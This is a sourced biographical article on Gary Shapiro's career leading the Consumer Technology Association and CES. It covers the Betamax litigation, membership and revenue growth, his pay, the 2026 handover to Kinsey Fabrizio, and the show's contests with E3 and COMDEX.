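# Gary Shapiro: his career at the Consumer Technology Association and CES

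## From law student to head of the industry group, 1978 to 1991

Gary Shapiro is an American lawyer, lobbyist and author who ran the main US trade group for consumer electronics for about 35 years. The group, now called the Consumer Technology Association (CTA), owns CES, the technology trade show held in Las Vegas each January. Kinsey Fabrizio succeeded Shapiro as chief executive on 1 May 2026. Shapiro remains executive chair, the head of CTA's executive board, and has held that post since 1 January 2026, according to the Consumer Technology Association (2026). Fortune also listed him as executive chair in October, when it published his column on why trade shows matter, *Gary Shapiro* (2026).

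A trade association is a nonprofit body that companies in one industry join and fund to deal with problems they share. It lobbies legislators and regulators, sets technical standards, publishes research and holds events. Standards let one company's device work with another's, which no single maker can arrange alone. By CTA's own account, in the 1980s Shapiro's group helped introduce stereo television, for which it received an Emmy in 1986, and contributed to a common control system for household devices. It was also accredited as a standards developer by the American National Standards Institute, according to ANSI's *People on the Move* (2013). Michael Petricone, the association's senior vice president for government affairs, said in a statement carried by the trade magazine Residential Systems that member companies consistently ranked lobbying as a top benefit, though he had an interest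 in saying so because he ran it.

When Shapiro arrived, the association was called the Consumer Electronics Group and was a division of the Electronic Industries Association (EIA). According to a Science Museum Group archive, the EIA in its later years also had divisions for components, semiconductors, government electronics and telecommunications. The consumer division became the Consumer Electronics Association (CEA) in 1999 and took its present name in 2015.

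### Binghamton, Jones Beach and Georgetown

Shapiro got his first management experience at concerts. As a college student he set up audio systems and mixed sound for bands, which led to a job at the Jones Beach Theater on Long Island, where the bandleader Guy Lombardo was playing every night. "I was managing 100 people at the age of 20," he said in *Gary Shapiro*, a late 2008 profile in TV Technology. He thought he got the job because the way people ran concerts annoyed him and because he had "a sense of order". Shapiro is the only source for this account.

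Shapiro graduated from Binghamton University in New York State with a double major in economics and psychology, according to the Computer History Museum's *Gary Shapiro*. He then studied law at Georgetown in Washington, in the class of 1980, according to Georgetown Law's announcement of an *Alumni Book Talk and Fireside Chat with Gary Shapiro* (2025). He also worked as an assistant to a member of Congress. *Gary Shapiro*, a biography from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, places that job after "an extended tenure in law". That can hardly be right, since the same biography has him at the association by 1982, two years after law school.

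Shapiro's most important job as a student was at the law firm Squire, Sanders and Dempsey. His mentor there was J. Edward Day, a former Postmaster General under President Kennedy, who represented the EIA's consumer division. CTA says Shapiro first came into contact with the industry in 1978, as a law student working for the firm. TV Technology says he joined the firm in 1979, aged 22. He turned 22 in late August 1978, so the age fits either year. CTA's date is probably slightly preferable because its account is more specific. He was still a student in either case, and he later said that Day soon had him following a lawsuit against Sony.

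### The Betamax case

Sony began selling the Betamax, a home video recorder, in November 1975. Viewers could record a programme off the air, even while out of the house, and watch it later. In 1976 two film studios, Universal City Studios and Walt Disney Productions, sued Sony in a federal court in California. They argued that people who taped the studios' programmes at home were infringing copyright, and that Sony was liable because it had marketed the machines. They sought damages from Sony, a share of its profits and an injunction against making and selling the Betamax, but sought nothing from the viewers.

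Sony won at trial in 1979. The judge held that taping free broadcasts at home for private use was "fair use", the exception in copyright law that allows some copying without permission. He added that Sony would not be liable even if home taping did infringe, because a recorder was an ordinary product like a typewriter or a camera, and commerce would suffer if makers were liable for whatever buyers did with such products.

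On 19 October 1981 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed the trial judge on nearly everything. Wallace (1984), in *Copyright Law*, a briefing for Congress by its research service, sets out the reasoning. The judges said fair use protected purposes such as news reporting, teaching and research, where the copy did not compete with the original, and they found no exemption for home video taping in the Copyright Act. They held Sony liable and sent the case back for the trial court to choose a remedy. Shapiro has since told audiences that the court ruled the VCR (videocassette recorder) illegal, which simplifies the ruling slightly. An injunction was possible, but the appeals judges had suggested a compulsory licence, under which recorders could have stayed on sale while the studios collected payment.

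According to Shapiro, manufacturers including 3M, General Electric and RCA began meeting weekly with retailers and consumer groups after the ruling, and the meetings turned into the Home Recording Rights Coalition. Gizmodo's *Your Right to Record Movies Off TV Came 30 Years Ago* calls the coalition "hastily-assembled". The coalition sought a change in the law and argued for it in its *Compendium of Arguments in Support of Legislation to Exempt from Copyright Infringement*, a copy of which reached the Reagan White House.

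Two days after the ruling, Senator Dennis DeConcini and Representative Stanford Parris introduced bills to exempt private taping. About three million Americans owned recorders by then, so the bills had a constituency. *Consumer Rights v. Studio Greed*, a campaign handout from the time, counted nine co-sponsors in the Senate and more than 60 in the House. In December Senator Charles Mathias offered the studios' alternative, which would let viewers tape freely but make manufacturers pay a royalty on every recorder and blank tape, at a rate set by a federal tribunal. The handout called this a "royalty tax".

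The fight also extended to video rental. Under the "first sale" doctrine, anyone who buys a legitimate copy of a work may resell it, lend it or rent it out. A shop could therefore buy one cassette of a film and rent it out many times without paying the studio again. A House bill from Representative Don Edwards combined the royalty with a ban on renting out films or records without the copyright owner's permission. Jack Valenti, the film industry's chief lobbyist, supported the bill at hearings in April 1982. Nina Cornell, an economist, testified that the bill would raise rental prices significantly. The attorney Charles Ferris argued for the coalition that copyright exists to widen public access as well as to reward authors, and that taping had not harmed the studios.

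That Congress passed none of the bills. In 1983 Mathias and Edwards split their proposal into three, covering home taping, record rental and video rental. The coalition defended video rental, but Shapiro told an industry audience in 2002, as the electronics trade paper TWICE reported, that it had not fought over the rental of audio products. In a separate interview with TWICE that year, he put the protection of "home recording and video rental rights" high among the things he was proud of.

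While Congress argued, the Supreme Court agreed in June 1982 to hear the case. The justices heard argument in January 1983, could not reach a decision that term, and heard the case again in October. They ruled for Sony by five votes to four on 17 January 1984. Justice John Paul Stevens's opinion in *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984) rests on two related grounds.

One rule is that selling copying equipment does not make a company liable for its customers' infringement so long as the product is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Sony had contact with its customers only at the moment of sale and had no control over what they taped afterwards.

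The other ground was that the Betamax had the substantial lawful use this rule requires. Most owners used it for "time-shifting", which means recording a programme to watch it once, later. In the studios' own survey, about three quarters of owners used the machine this way at least half the time. The majority held that private time-shifting was lawful for two reasons. Many copyright owners did not mind it, as officials from professional baseball, football, basketball and hockey had testified, and the studios had failed to prove that it had harmed them or was likely to. So even unauthorised taping of the studios' own programmes counted as fair use. The ruling was limited because the trial had dealt only with free broadcasts and private use, and not with pay television, cable or the passing of tapes to other people.

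By 1986 half of American homes had a VCR, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Betamax Case*.

The 2002 interview in TWICE is often useful, but its introduction wrongly dates the Supreme Court's ruling to 1982, which is when the Court took the case. Shapiro gave the correct year and vote in his speech in autumn 2002.

### What Shapiro did in it

CTA says that Shapiro "served as the leading voice" in the Betamax case. The trade publication TWICE describes a smaller role, saying he was an associate at Day's firm who helped prepare the case for the Supreme Court.

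The court record fits the smaller role. Dean Dunlavey argued for Sony, and two other lawyers joined him on the briefs. Day's firm represented the Consumer Electronics Group, and Day filed a brief for it as a friend of the court, meaning an outsider with an interest in the result. His was one of fifteen such briefs on Sony's side. Shapiro's name is not on it, but he may still have worked on it, since he was barely a year out of law school when the Ninth Circuit ruled and junior lawyers often draft what senior ones sign. Even so, this record is hard to reconcile with calling him a "leading voice," and Ferris spoke for the coalition in the congressional hearings of 1982.

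Shapiro left the law firm in 1982, probably in the second half of the year, before either Supreme Court argument. He then handled government affairs for the industry while the royalty and rental bills were still pending. His larger contribution may well have been to the lobbying in Congress, though the evidence for it is mostly his job title. CTA's phrase suits his later career better. He went on to chair the coalition, which TV Technology's *CE arm challenges RIAA on fair use* later described as an arm of the association. He was still defending the ruling decades afterwards, and in the Los Angeles Times' *Betamax Legacy Plays On* he called it "the high-water mark for the growth of technology".

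### Rising through the EIA

Shapiro said he changed jobs because he wanted to be part of CES after attending its summer show in Chicago in "maybe June 1982", while still at the law firm. When the offer came, Day expected the pace to be slow and advised him to turn it down. "People who work for associations go there to retire or die," Day said, as Shapiro recalled it to TWICE. Shapiro accepted anyway, joining a small group with about 60 member companies. It had a dozen employees in Washington under Jack Wayman, the founder of CES, and ten more in Chicago who ran the winter and summer shows.

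The evidence for dating the move to 1982 is much better than for 1981, the year CTA now gives. The association gave him a watch for his twentieth anniversary in 2002. TWICE's *Marking Gary Shapiro's 30 Years At CEA* also counted from 1982 a decade later, TV Technology credited him with 26 years' service at the end of 2008, and ITIF gives 1982 too. Shapiro remembers seeing CES as an outside lawyer in June 1982, which rules out 1981 if he has the month right. The confusion most likely arose because he was already working full time on the industry's business in 1981, while still at the law firm.

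Sources also differ on his first title. The thirtieth-anniversary column says Wayman hired him as general counsel, the organisation's chief lawyer, but TWICE had earlier said he joined as government affairs director. Government affairs probably came first, since CTA lists general counsel among his later promotions. The columnist remembered interviewing him as general counsel in the mid-1980s.

By November 1988 Shapiro was the EIA's vice president for government affairs. Some American companies wanted federal money to develop high-definition television. The Los Angeles Times' *Industry Asks U.S. for Help in Developing New TV Sets* reports that Shapiro asked whether that was "a wise use of taxpayer dollars" and whether one government-backed company would end up with a guaranteed market. French and Dutch companies owned many of the best-known American brands and still made sets in the United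 States, so a programme to favour domestic firms threatened a good part of the industry he represented. At about the same time the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology, listed him as staff vice president for government and legal affairs at the Consumer Electronics Group.

Shapiro took the top job in 1990 or 1991. He told TWICE that he was offered it in 1990, and said elsewhere in the interview that he "first took this job in 1990". CTA says he began leading the group in 1991. Broadband Breakfast's *CTA Names Kinsey Fabrizio CEO as Gary Shapiro Shifts to Executive Chair* (2026) gives the same year, though its reporter may have followed CTA. An offer in 1990 and a start in 1991 would explain most of these accounts, and 1991 is the better date for the start. He was certainly a senior figure by 29 October 1991, when the witness list in the U.S. Senate's *The Audio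 Home Recording Act of 1991* (1991) gave his title as group vice president of the Consumer Electronics Group. This was probably the EIA's title for the head of the division.

Before accepting the job, Shapiro talked it over with Jerry Kalov, a veteran electronics executive who became his closest adviser. The division was still what Shapiro called "a big boys club", open only to manufacturers and mostly to large ones. He wanted to know whether he would be free to broaden the definition of consumer electronics, pursue new technologies and bring in smaller companies. Kalov assured him that the board would approve, and Shapiro took the job in 1990 on that assurance. He made those changes, and by 2002 the association had more than 1,000 members.

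## Running the association: members, the 2015 name change and the handover

### Opening the club

When Shapiro took over, the association was a small club, mostly of large manufacturers. Its members sold similar products and wanted similar things from Congress, and a technical committee could bring together companies that made up much of the market. But if it stayed that way, its fortunes would depend on a few companies and on televisions and stereos remaining important. Admitting any company involved in consumer technology would bring in more dues, more exhibitors for CES and a stronger claim to speak for an industry in Washington. The risk was that members would want opposite things, and the association would have to pick a side, find a position bland enough for everyone or keep quiet.

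Shapiro had settled on growth before he took the job. "I insisted we be allowed to grow," he said in January 2023 on the podcast of History Factory, a firm that works on company histories. He said he is "not a big fan of strategic planning", so to pick new fields, his senior staff write two pages every couple of years on where they want to be in five years, and then take opportunities as they come. Some of the fields they picked came to nothing, but health technology has lasted for more than a decade.

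The first rivalry he had to manage was between the Audio and Video Divisions of the old membership. When he took the job, he asked what could bring them together, and the answer was home theatre, which gave both divisions something to sell to the same customer. He told TWICE in 2002 that the association had popularised the idea but had not invented the phrase. He also said that the job was tough when the industry was divided, and that there had been "a little of that recently".

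Wider membership made such divisions more likely. By 2015 the members included Uber and Lyft as well as Ford and BMW, which could lose car sales to ride-hailing. They also included the film studio Twentieth Century Fox, although Hollywood had tried during the Betamax years to make the association's members pay a royalty on every recorder.

CTA's rules limit newcomers' influence. Consultants, research analysts and venture capital firms join as "industry associates", who have no general right to vote under CTA's bylaws. A nominating committee proposes a list of executive board members, and voting members can only accept it, reject it or abstain, according to the 2023 tax filing reproduced in Siviq's *Consumer Technology Association*. This makes it hard for one faction to take over the board, but it also favours the people already running the association.

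### Leaving the EIA

The organisation traces its origins to the Radio Manufacturers Association, founded in 1924. It changed its name twice in the early 1950s as television and other electronics grew, and became the EIA in 1957. The EIA's consumer division became the Consumer Electronics Manufacturers Association in 1995 and the CEA in 1999. Dropping "Manufacturers" suited a group that had already begun to admit other kinds of company.

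CTA usually presents these names as a single line of descent, which is slightly misleading. The Radio Manufacturers Association became the whole EIA, while CTA descends from only one part of the EIA. CTA nevertheless celebrated its hundredth anniversary in 2024, according to the *Consumer Technology Association (CTA) Update* (2024) in a motion-picture engineering journal. The present corporation was formed in 1999, according to CTA's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2022).

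The break with the EIA was gradual. *Consumer Electronics Association Disrupts Itself*, an article in the magazine Associations Now, reports that the EIA spun off its consumer arm and wound down by 1999. The EIA cannot have wound down by then, because Shapiro told TWICE in 2002 that his group was a separate corporation but still had "a contractual relationship with EIA".

### The 2015 name change

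The Consumer Technology Association adopted its present name on 10 November 2015, announcing it that day at CES Unveiled New York, a half-day preview of the January show. The members had ratified the change at their annual meeting, held during a conference in New York. CTA did not give the vote tally in its announcement.

Shapiro argued for the change in a post on Medium that day, writing that "electronics" was "limiting" and left out what was happening in wireless, the internet, cars and health. A month later, in Radio World's *From “Electronics” to “Technology”*, he called the change "less revolutionary than evolutionary" and argued that much of what the industry was making was smart and connected without being electronics in the traditional sense. His list of "non-hardware innovators" among the members included Google, Netflix, Uber, Expedia and Yelp, which mostly sell services, but also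 BMW and Ford, which make hardware. Still, he was basically right that a name built around devices no longer described a membership that included a search engine and a video streaming service.

CTA said it kept the show's name because CES had become a global brand, even though the E stood for "electronics", the word Shapiro was trying to drop. The association changed its web address from CE.org to CTA.tech immediately, but warned that some visitors to CES in January 2016 would still see signs with its old name.

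The new name came with a new lobbying effort. Politico reported that the group was planning a Disruptive Innovation Council to represent companies that challenged established businesses, and Associations Now gave Pandora, Uber and Lyft as examples. Politico said the association wanted a bigger part in debates over the on-demand economy as the 2016 presidential election approached. This was the riskiest part of the change, since it meant openly backing some members' business models when those models might threaten other members. The enthusiasm seems to have faded, as Shapiro said in the 2023 podcast that ride sharing and home sharing had been the big topic five years earlier but had since become "a little less important".

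### Why the membership fell

Membership rose from 60 or 70 companies around 1990 to more than 1,000 in 2002, and had passed 2,200 by 2009, according to an archived copy of the Consumer Electronics Association's *Regular Membership Overview*. CTA gave the same figure when it changed its name in 2015, and again in a biography that the Consumer Technology Association (2020) supplied to a House committee. Membership then dropped. Shapiro put it at 1,500 in January 2023, CTA put it at 1,300 in November 2024, and it is about 1,200 in 2026.

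One possible explanation is that CTA changed how it sorts its members. In 2009 it had separate categories for regular members, retailers, installers and associates. By 2022 companies such as John Deere, the tractor maker, wanted to join but could not work out which category they belonged in, Fabrizio told Associations Now (2022). CTA cut the categories to three: core members, which make technology products; associates, which sell services to them; and non-profits.

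The timing of the new system fits the drop, but merging categories would not by itself reduce the number of members. The new system can explain the drop only if CTA also stopped counting some kinds of member or cleaned up its list. A clean-up is quite likely, because the old figure looks out of date. It would be strange for an association to have 2,200 members in 2009, 2015 and 2020 when so many technology companies started and failed in between.

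CTA collected $5.2 million in dues from members in 2020 and $5.3 million in 2021, which suggests that paying membership did not collapse during the first two years of the pandemic. Dues are only a rough guide to the number of members, though, because small companies pay little. The lowest rate in the Consumer Electronics Association's *Associate Membership Overview*, from 2009, was $1,000 a year. If 700 companies paying that rate had left, dues would have fallen by only $700,000, and higher fees for the remaining members could have offset the loss.

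So the drop to 1,500 was probably in large part a correction, though CTA may also have lost members. The decline since then came after the new categories were in place, so the most likely reason for it is that more companies have left than joined.

### Testing the claim of tenfold growth

The Consumer Technology Association says its membership, revenue and assets "expanded tenfold" under Shapiro. Broadband Breakfast repeated the claim in its report on the succession but cited no separate evidence.

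The claim is true for membership, and even understates the growth. Membership rose from 70 companies to 1,200, a seventeenfold increase, and at its peak was more than thirty times the original number. The newer members are mostly much smaller, though. In 2015 CTA said that 80 per cent were small businesses and start-ups.

Revenue and assets are harder to check because the figures in ProPublica's *Consumer Technology Association*, taken from the association's annual public tax returns (Form 990), begin in 2011, twenty years into Shapiro's tenure. Revenue that year was $68.7 million. Siviq's *Consumer Technology Association* lists $153.8 million for 2024, a little more than double. Assets rose from $159.9 million at the end of 2010 to $433.3 million at the end of 2024.

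If revenue has grown tenfold since 1991, it would have started at about $15 million and grown roughly 8 per cent a year up to 2011, against about 6 per cent a year afterwards. That is quite believable for a group that was expanding quickly. Assets would have started at about $43 million. The claim may well be right for both revenue and assets, but CTA has not published the early figures with it. Consumer prices rose about 2.3-fold between 1991 and 2024, so a tenfold rise in dollars would be a little over fourfold in real terms.

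CTA's assets at the end of 2024 included $123.1 million in advance payments that it had not yet earned, presumably mostly from companies that had booked space at the next CES. Subtracting these payments and its other liabilities leaves net assets of $293.9 million, about three times as much as in 2010.

### An association that lives off its show

Nearly all the association's money comes from CES. The show brought in $114 million in 2018, according to the blogger Paddock's *Executive Compensation at the Consumer Technology Association (CTA)* (2021), and $118 million in 2019, according to Paddock's *Executive Compensation at the Consumer Technology Association (2020)* (2022). The tax return for 2020, which ProPublica reproduces, lists $121.4 million from CES and $5.2 million in dues. The dues would have covered about a sixth of that year's payroll and benefits.

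| Year | CTA revenue | Revenue from CES | CES share | Shapiro's total pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $126.4m | $114m | 90% | $3.38m |
| 2019 | $138.8m | $118m | 85% | $2.84m |
| 2020 | $130.0m | $121.4m | 93% | $3.59m |
| 2021 | $25.5m | $12.7m | 50% | $3.37m |
| 2022 | $81.4m | – | – | $3.78m |
| 2023 | $115.4m | – | – | $3.87m |
| 2024 | $153.8m | – | – | $4.39m |

CES, dues and some smaller services brought in $123.8 million in 2024. If dues were still about $5 million, CES supplied a little over three quarters of CTA's total revenue. That share was lower than usual because CTA's investment earnings were unusually high, at $28.9 million.

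This arrangement lets CTA charge small companies little while paying for lobbying, research and standards on a scale that dues could not support. Its weakness became obvious in 2021, when the show went online, revenue fell by 80 per cent and CTA lost $27.0 million. CTA lost another $10.5 million in 2022. It could absorb both losses because it had built up $275.3 million in net assets by the end of 2020, and it returned to surplus in 2023.

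The money also paid for a much larger staff. The group had just over 20 employees when Shapiro arrived and reported 209 in 2024. CTA says Shapiro introduced help with student loans and a forgivable $40,000 loan for staff who buy a home near the office. CTA also set up a $15 million fund to back founders from under-represented groups and a foundation to promote technology for older and disabled people, to which it gave about $1 million in 2024.

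### Shapiro's pay

Shapiro's total pay, including benefits and deferred compensation, rose by 72 per cent, from $2.55 million in 2013 to $4.39 million in 2024, while CTA's revenue grew by 80 per cent. The 2019 figure is low because the entry for "other compensation" was $56,136, compared with more than $660,000 in the years on either side. In 2021, when revenue collapsed, his pay fell by about 6 per cent.

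Siviq calculates that in 2023 CTA paid its top officer more than 96 per cent of nonprofits with assets between $250 million and $1 billion did. The comparison is rough, because few of those nonprofits run a trade show that earns more than $100 million a year.

CTA told the tax authorities that independent people had reviewed his pay against comparable salaries. Its 2023 return also says that the compensation committee and the chief operating officer together set the targets in his contract. The chief operating officer was also CTA's treasurer, and Shapiro helped to set that officer's pay. That was a poor arrangement, even if the committee had the final say. The 2024 return mentions only the committee.

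### Outside posts

Shapiro has also sat on the boards of several other organisations, mostly in technology and in Virginia, where CTA has its offices. The available dates for these roles are incomplete. Tax databases mix his records with those of other men called Gary Shapiro, including the president of an orangutan charity, so a matching name alone is weak evidence that he served on a board.

Shapiro appears to hold only one current post, at the Focused Ultrasound Foundation, a medical charity. Its tax filings list him as a director every year from 2020 to 2024. The foundation's profile of him confirms that he is the same Gary Shapiro, though it still describes him as CTA's chief executive.

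Three other posts were current when the Computer History Museum published its biography of Shapiro in about 2013, but may since have ended:

- **Northern Virginia Technology Council:** board member in about 2013, with a matching name in its tax filing for 2021.
- **Economic Club of Washington:** board member in about 2013.
- **State Department:** member of its Advisory Committee on International Communications and Information Policy in about 2013.

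By then he had also left George Mason University's governing Board of Visitors and Virginia's Commission on Information Technology.

### The handover to Kinsey Fabrizio

Fabrizio joined the association in 2008 and worked on digital health before taking charge of membership and CES. CTA credits her with modernising the membership categories. She became president in 2024, while Shapiro remained chief executive. An undated biography from before he became executive chair gives his title as "CEO and Vice Chair", so he was probably moving towards the board in stages.

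CTA announced the final step of the handover on 10 February 2026, and Shapiro called it "part of a long-planned succession". Ehart's article in the trade publication CEO Update, *In leading CTA, Shapiro guided course of technology* (2026), describes Fabrizio as Shapiro's "handpicked successor" and reports that Shapiro insists he is not retiring.

Shapiro's new post differs from the one earlier chairs held. CTA's returns from 2013 to 2024 list the chair as unpaid, and the chair in 2015, Dan Pidgeon, was chairman of his own company, Starpower. Shapiro, who spent more than four decades on the staff, now leads the board to which Fabrizio answers. She gets an experienced adviser and says she appreciates his continued mentoring, but she may find it harder to reverse his decisions. If CTA keeps to its usual timetable, it will disclose what it pays him as executive chair for 2026 in late 2027.

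Shapiro has kept much of the public side of the job as a spokesperson for both CTA and CES, and in October he was still arguing in Fortune for the value of trade shows. But by the end of June, CTA was attributing its comments on the North American trade agreement to its president and chief executive, a post Fabrizio now holds.

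## Running CES, the annual trade show

CES began in 1967 as a show where manufacturers previewed the year's new products for retailers. Under Shapiro it came to provide most of the association's income, so a serious mistake with the show could hurt CTA more than a lost vote in Congress.

### Who pays and who comes

A trade show organiser rents a large hall and lets floor space to exhibitors, who also pay to build and staff their booths. Morris (2022), in *What CES 2022 taught us about the future of trade shows*, put the cost of a small booth at $10,000 to $15,000. Organisers can also charge visitors, and according to the Los Angeles Times' *Comdex Goes Dark for the First Time*, show operators earn as much from admission as from floor space. This is very unlikely to have been true of CES for most of Shapiro's tenure, because it had only 3,377 paying conference delegates in 2007 and CTA did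 not introduce registration fees until 2016.

Exhibitors pay because their customers, rivals and the press are all in one place for a few days. In his October column, Shapiro describes a show as a temporary marketplace, a product launch and an intelligence operation against competitors. A visitor can watch a demonstration, question the people behind the product and compare it with a rival's. He says people at CES report an average of 29 meetings, and that 68 per cent make new business contacts. Both figures are self-reported, and neither measures sales. He concedes that the return on a show is harder to measure than that on advertising, and that some exhibitors waste their money by turning up without a plan.

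eWeek's *Shows No-Shows* calls critical mass "the name of the game" in this business. Buyers come to see exhibitors, exhibitors come to meet buyers, and reporters come because both are there. A big show is therefore hard for a newcomer to dislodge. The same process can also run backwards, because when a few large exhibitors leave, visitors have less reason to come and the remaining exhibitors get less for their money.

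Retailers make up a much smaller share of CES visitors than they once did. International CES's *Preliminary Attendee Highlight Document* (2007) counted 20,362 retail buyers, nearly a quarter of the visitors who were not exhibitors, press, speakers or analysts. The Consumer Technology Association's *Attendance Audit Summary* (2026) lists 4,927 people from retail, less than 6 per cent of the comparable group. The categories may not match exactly, but that can't explain so large a drop. Advertising and marketing now account for 7,661 visitors, more than retail. Car electronics spent years in a part of the convention centre that Lashinsky's *How CES Became the Biggest Show in Tech* (2016) called a "backwater", before carmakers and technology companies made vehicles a main attraction. Shapiro told History Factory that he had expected companies in different industries to need one another and had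 wanted CES to be where they met.

### Losing the video game industry

When Shapiro took over, CES was held twice a year, in Las Vegas in January and in Chicago in June. Game companies had introduced many of their best-known machines at CES, but they resented their treatment there. According to *The Ratings Game, Part 4*, a history of the games business in the early 1990s, the organisers put them in odd corners of the hall among soft-porn and workout videos. Their industry's American revenue was by then approaching $5 billion a year.

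The game companies complained to Shapiro. For the summer show of 1993, the organisers promised them "interactive showcase pavilions", which turned out to be tents in an unused car park. It rained throughout, and leaks ruined several exhibits. Tom Kalinske, who ran Sega's American business, told his staff they would never come back. In GamesIndustry.biz's *The life and death of E3*, he sets the same story in Las Vegas. Chicago is more likely, since the account set there gives a date and includes a second witness to the tents. Sega returned in 1994, when most of the game companies exhibited in the basement of Chicago's convention centre.

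By then the game companies had their own trade association, the Interactive Digital Software Association, which they had formed to rate games by age after Senate hearings on violence. Pat Ferrell, the editor of the magazine GamePro, persuaded the magazine's parent company to launch a rival show and offer the association a 5 per cent stake. Attendance at the summer CES was falling, so Shapiro planned four smaller specialist shows for 1995. His counter-offer to the game companies was one of these, a show for games and home computing in Philadelphia in May.

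Nintendo wanted to stay with CES because it could offer more than 120,000 visitors. To counter this, Ferrell booked his own show in Los Angeles for the same days as the CES show in Philadelphia, so every company had to choose between them. Sony chose Los Angeles. Ferrell recalls that Shapiro then phoned him, said "You win" and hung up.

Mary Dolaher, who ran E3 for most of its life, recalled many years later to GamesIndustry.biz that Shapiro used the name "Black Thursday" for the day companies were faxing in their CES cancellations every half hour. The first E3 opened on 11 May 1995 with 350 exhibitors and drew almost 38,000 people. The summer CES in Chicago had ended in 1994, and Xconomy's *Seven Questions for the CEO of the Consumer Electronics Association* dates the once-a-year format to about 1998.

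"We lost Summer CES to E3," Shapiro told TWICE in 2002, adding that it was not something E3 had gained. He said he had disagreed with his board about the game companies and had "fought and lost on that one." He also said someone had predicted that they would come back on their knees. Kalinske said CES "didn't care a jot about video games".

Both men blame CES, and both could be right if the board was dismissive and Shapiro was not. His plan for a separate games show suggests that he took the complaints seriously by 1994. But he is the only source for the argument with the board, and his own staff ran CES when the game companies were put in a car park one summer and a basement the next, so he deserves a good share of the blame. His plan would have given those companies better space in Philadelphia, but still at somebody else's show. E3 gave their association a share of the income and, within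 a few years, ownership of the whole event. The games association could then rely on income from a show, much as Shapiro's did.

### The contest with COMDEX

CES did better against COMDEX, the computer industry's show, held in Las Vegas each autumn. COMDEX was the bigger show in the 1990s. It peaked in 1998 with 212,000 visitors and 2,480 exhibitors, according to GameSpot's *Comdex 2004 canceled* (2004).

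Shapiro says he won by turning COMDEX's strengths against it, an explanation he also gives in his book *Ninja Innovation*. CES defined consumer electronics broadly enough to include the computing products shown at COMDEX. It then recruited COMDEX's headline speakers, including Bill Gates of Microsoft, Larry Ellison of Oracle and John Chambers of Cisco. Gates and Chambers were still speaking at CES in 2007. Shapiro told TWICE that the association had made about thirty changes from around 1997, including bringing in corporate buyers, financiers and more of the press. He also said it put money back into CES, while the organisers of failed shows had "suck[ed] profit out".

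COMDEX had serious problems of its own, though, and they began early. IBM, Dell, Intel and AMD all declined booths in 1998, supposedly the show's peak, according to eWeek's *Exhibitor Shortage Puts Brakes on Comdex* (2004). The year before, IBM had complained to Reuters that COMDEX kept refusing an independent audit of its attendance. Shapiro and Fabrizio (2024) quote that complaint in *Beyond the Numbers* as a warning to other organisers. They have an obvious interest in the story, but they are quoting IBM directly. A commentator in Channel Insider's *The Decline and Rebirth of Comdex* says IBM left for a pettier reason: it missed a meeting and lost its prime position on the floor, and the organisers refused to give it back.

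Many of the companies that left the COMDEX hall rented hotel suites nearby and met customers there, R&D World reports. Fredric Rosen, who headed the company that owned COMDEX, complained to Computerworld New Zealand that firms called the show irrelevant "and then they're all in Las Vegas". COMDEX still drew the crowd, but some of the companies that profited most from it no longer paid to exhibit.

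Then the technology bust came, followed by the attacks of 11 September 2001. Attendance fell 41 per cent that year to 125,000, according to the Los Angeles Times. The owner filed for bankruptcy protection in 2003 with $370 million in debt. The last show, that November, attracted about 40,000 buyers and 550 exhibitors. The new owner called off the 2004 show in June, saying it had "postponed" it. Shapiro and Fabrizio date the cancellation to 2003, a year too early.

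Breadth alone cannot explain why CES won, because COMDEX broadened too, adding games, consumer electronics and some car technology. An executive at COMDEX's parent company told eWeek that being "more broad-based is key". The new exhibits attracted people who wanted to be entertained, and corporate buyers who could not get through the queues stayed away. CES probably suffered less from a mixed crowd because its exhibitors were already selling consumer products. CES also had an owner with no shareholders to pay.

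COMDEX would probably have collapsed even if Shapiro had done nothing. His achievement was having a credible alternative ready in the same city when its exhibitors were looking for one. This was more than luck, because he had started working on it several years before the bust.

### Counting the crowd

CES has had its attendance audited since 1997. Audits are meant to give exhibitors a reliable figure when they decide whether to buy space, because organisers have an incentive to exaggerate. Shapiro told Ryley (2025), in *Gary Shapiro Shares Insights from the CES 2025 Audit*, that the show's numbers fell "dramatically" from the association's own estimates after the first audit. The association had not realised how many people registered but never turned up.

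Trade Show Executive (2024) describes the CES audit. Before the show, the auditor checks how the registration system records people. During the show, the auditor visits about 100 randomly chosen exhibitors to confirm their presence and the rough size of their space. CTA then removes duplicate names, and the auditor searches the database itself and asks a sample of registrants whether they attended. CTA sees a draft before the report is final.

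The 2007 show makes a good example. The preliminary count was:

| Group | People |
|---|---|
| Visitors to the exhibits only | 82,745 |
| Exhibitors' staff | 49,894 |
| Press | 4,914 |
| Paying conference delegates | 3,377 |
| Financial and market analysts | 1,934 |
| Industry analysts | 540 |
| Speakers | 363 |
| **Total** | **143,767** |

The audited total was 143,695, only 72 below the headline figure, according to Widescreen Review's *CES Audit Confirms Largest Show Floor And International Attendance In CES History* (2007). More than a third of those people were there to staff the booths, so the 86,122 ordinary visitors and delegates were a better starting point for an exhibitor estimating its potential customers.

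The same preliminary document gave foreign attendance as 25,752, or 30 per cent, which overstated the foreign share. The foreign count included exhibitors and press, but the total used to calculate the percentage left them out. Foreigners were about 18 per cent of everyone there.

Attendance fell by a fifth during the recession, from 141,150 in 2008 to 113,085 in 2009, according to Next TV's *CES Attendance Figure Higher Than Originally Announced* (2009). It then grew until crowding became a problem. The 2015 show set a record of 176,676, according to the headline of TSNN's *2015 International CES Draws Record-breaking 176,676 Attendees* (2015), though the article itself gives 176,176. The association announced that it would limit attendance at the next show to 176,000 and introduced registration fees, but 177,393 people came, according to CE Pro's *Independent Audit Shows 177,393 CES 2016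 Attendees* (2016).

CES attendance peaked at 184,279 in 2017, according to TSNN's *CES 2024 Audit Verifies 138,700+ Attendees, Marking 20% Year-Over-Year Surge* (2024). Attendance was nearly as high in 2018, when a record 63,784 visitors came from abroad, according to Brown's *Audit Confirms CES 2018 as the Global Stage for Innovation* (2018).

The pandemic prevented people from gathering in person, so CTA held the January 2021 show online. In MarketScale's *How CEO Gary Shapiro Took CES 2021 Completely Virtual* (2021), Shapiro estimated an audience of 150,000, but online viewers are not comparable with people who travel to Las Vegas. CTA also lost most of its revenue from exhibitors.

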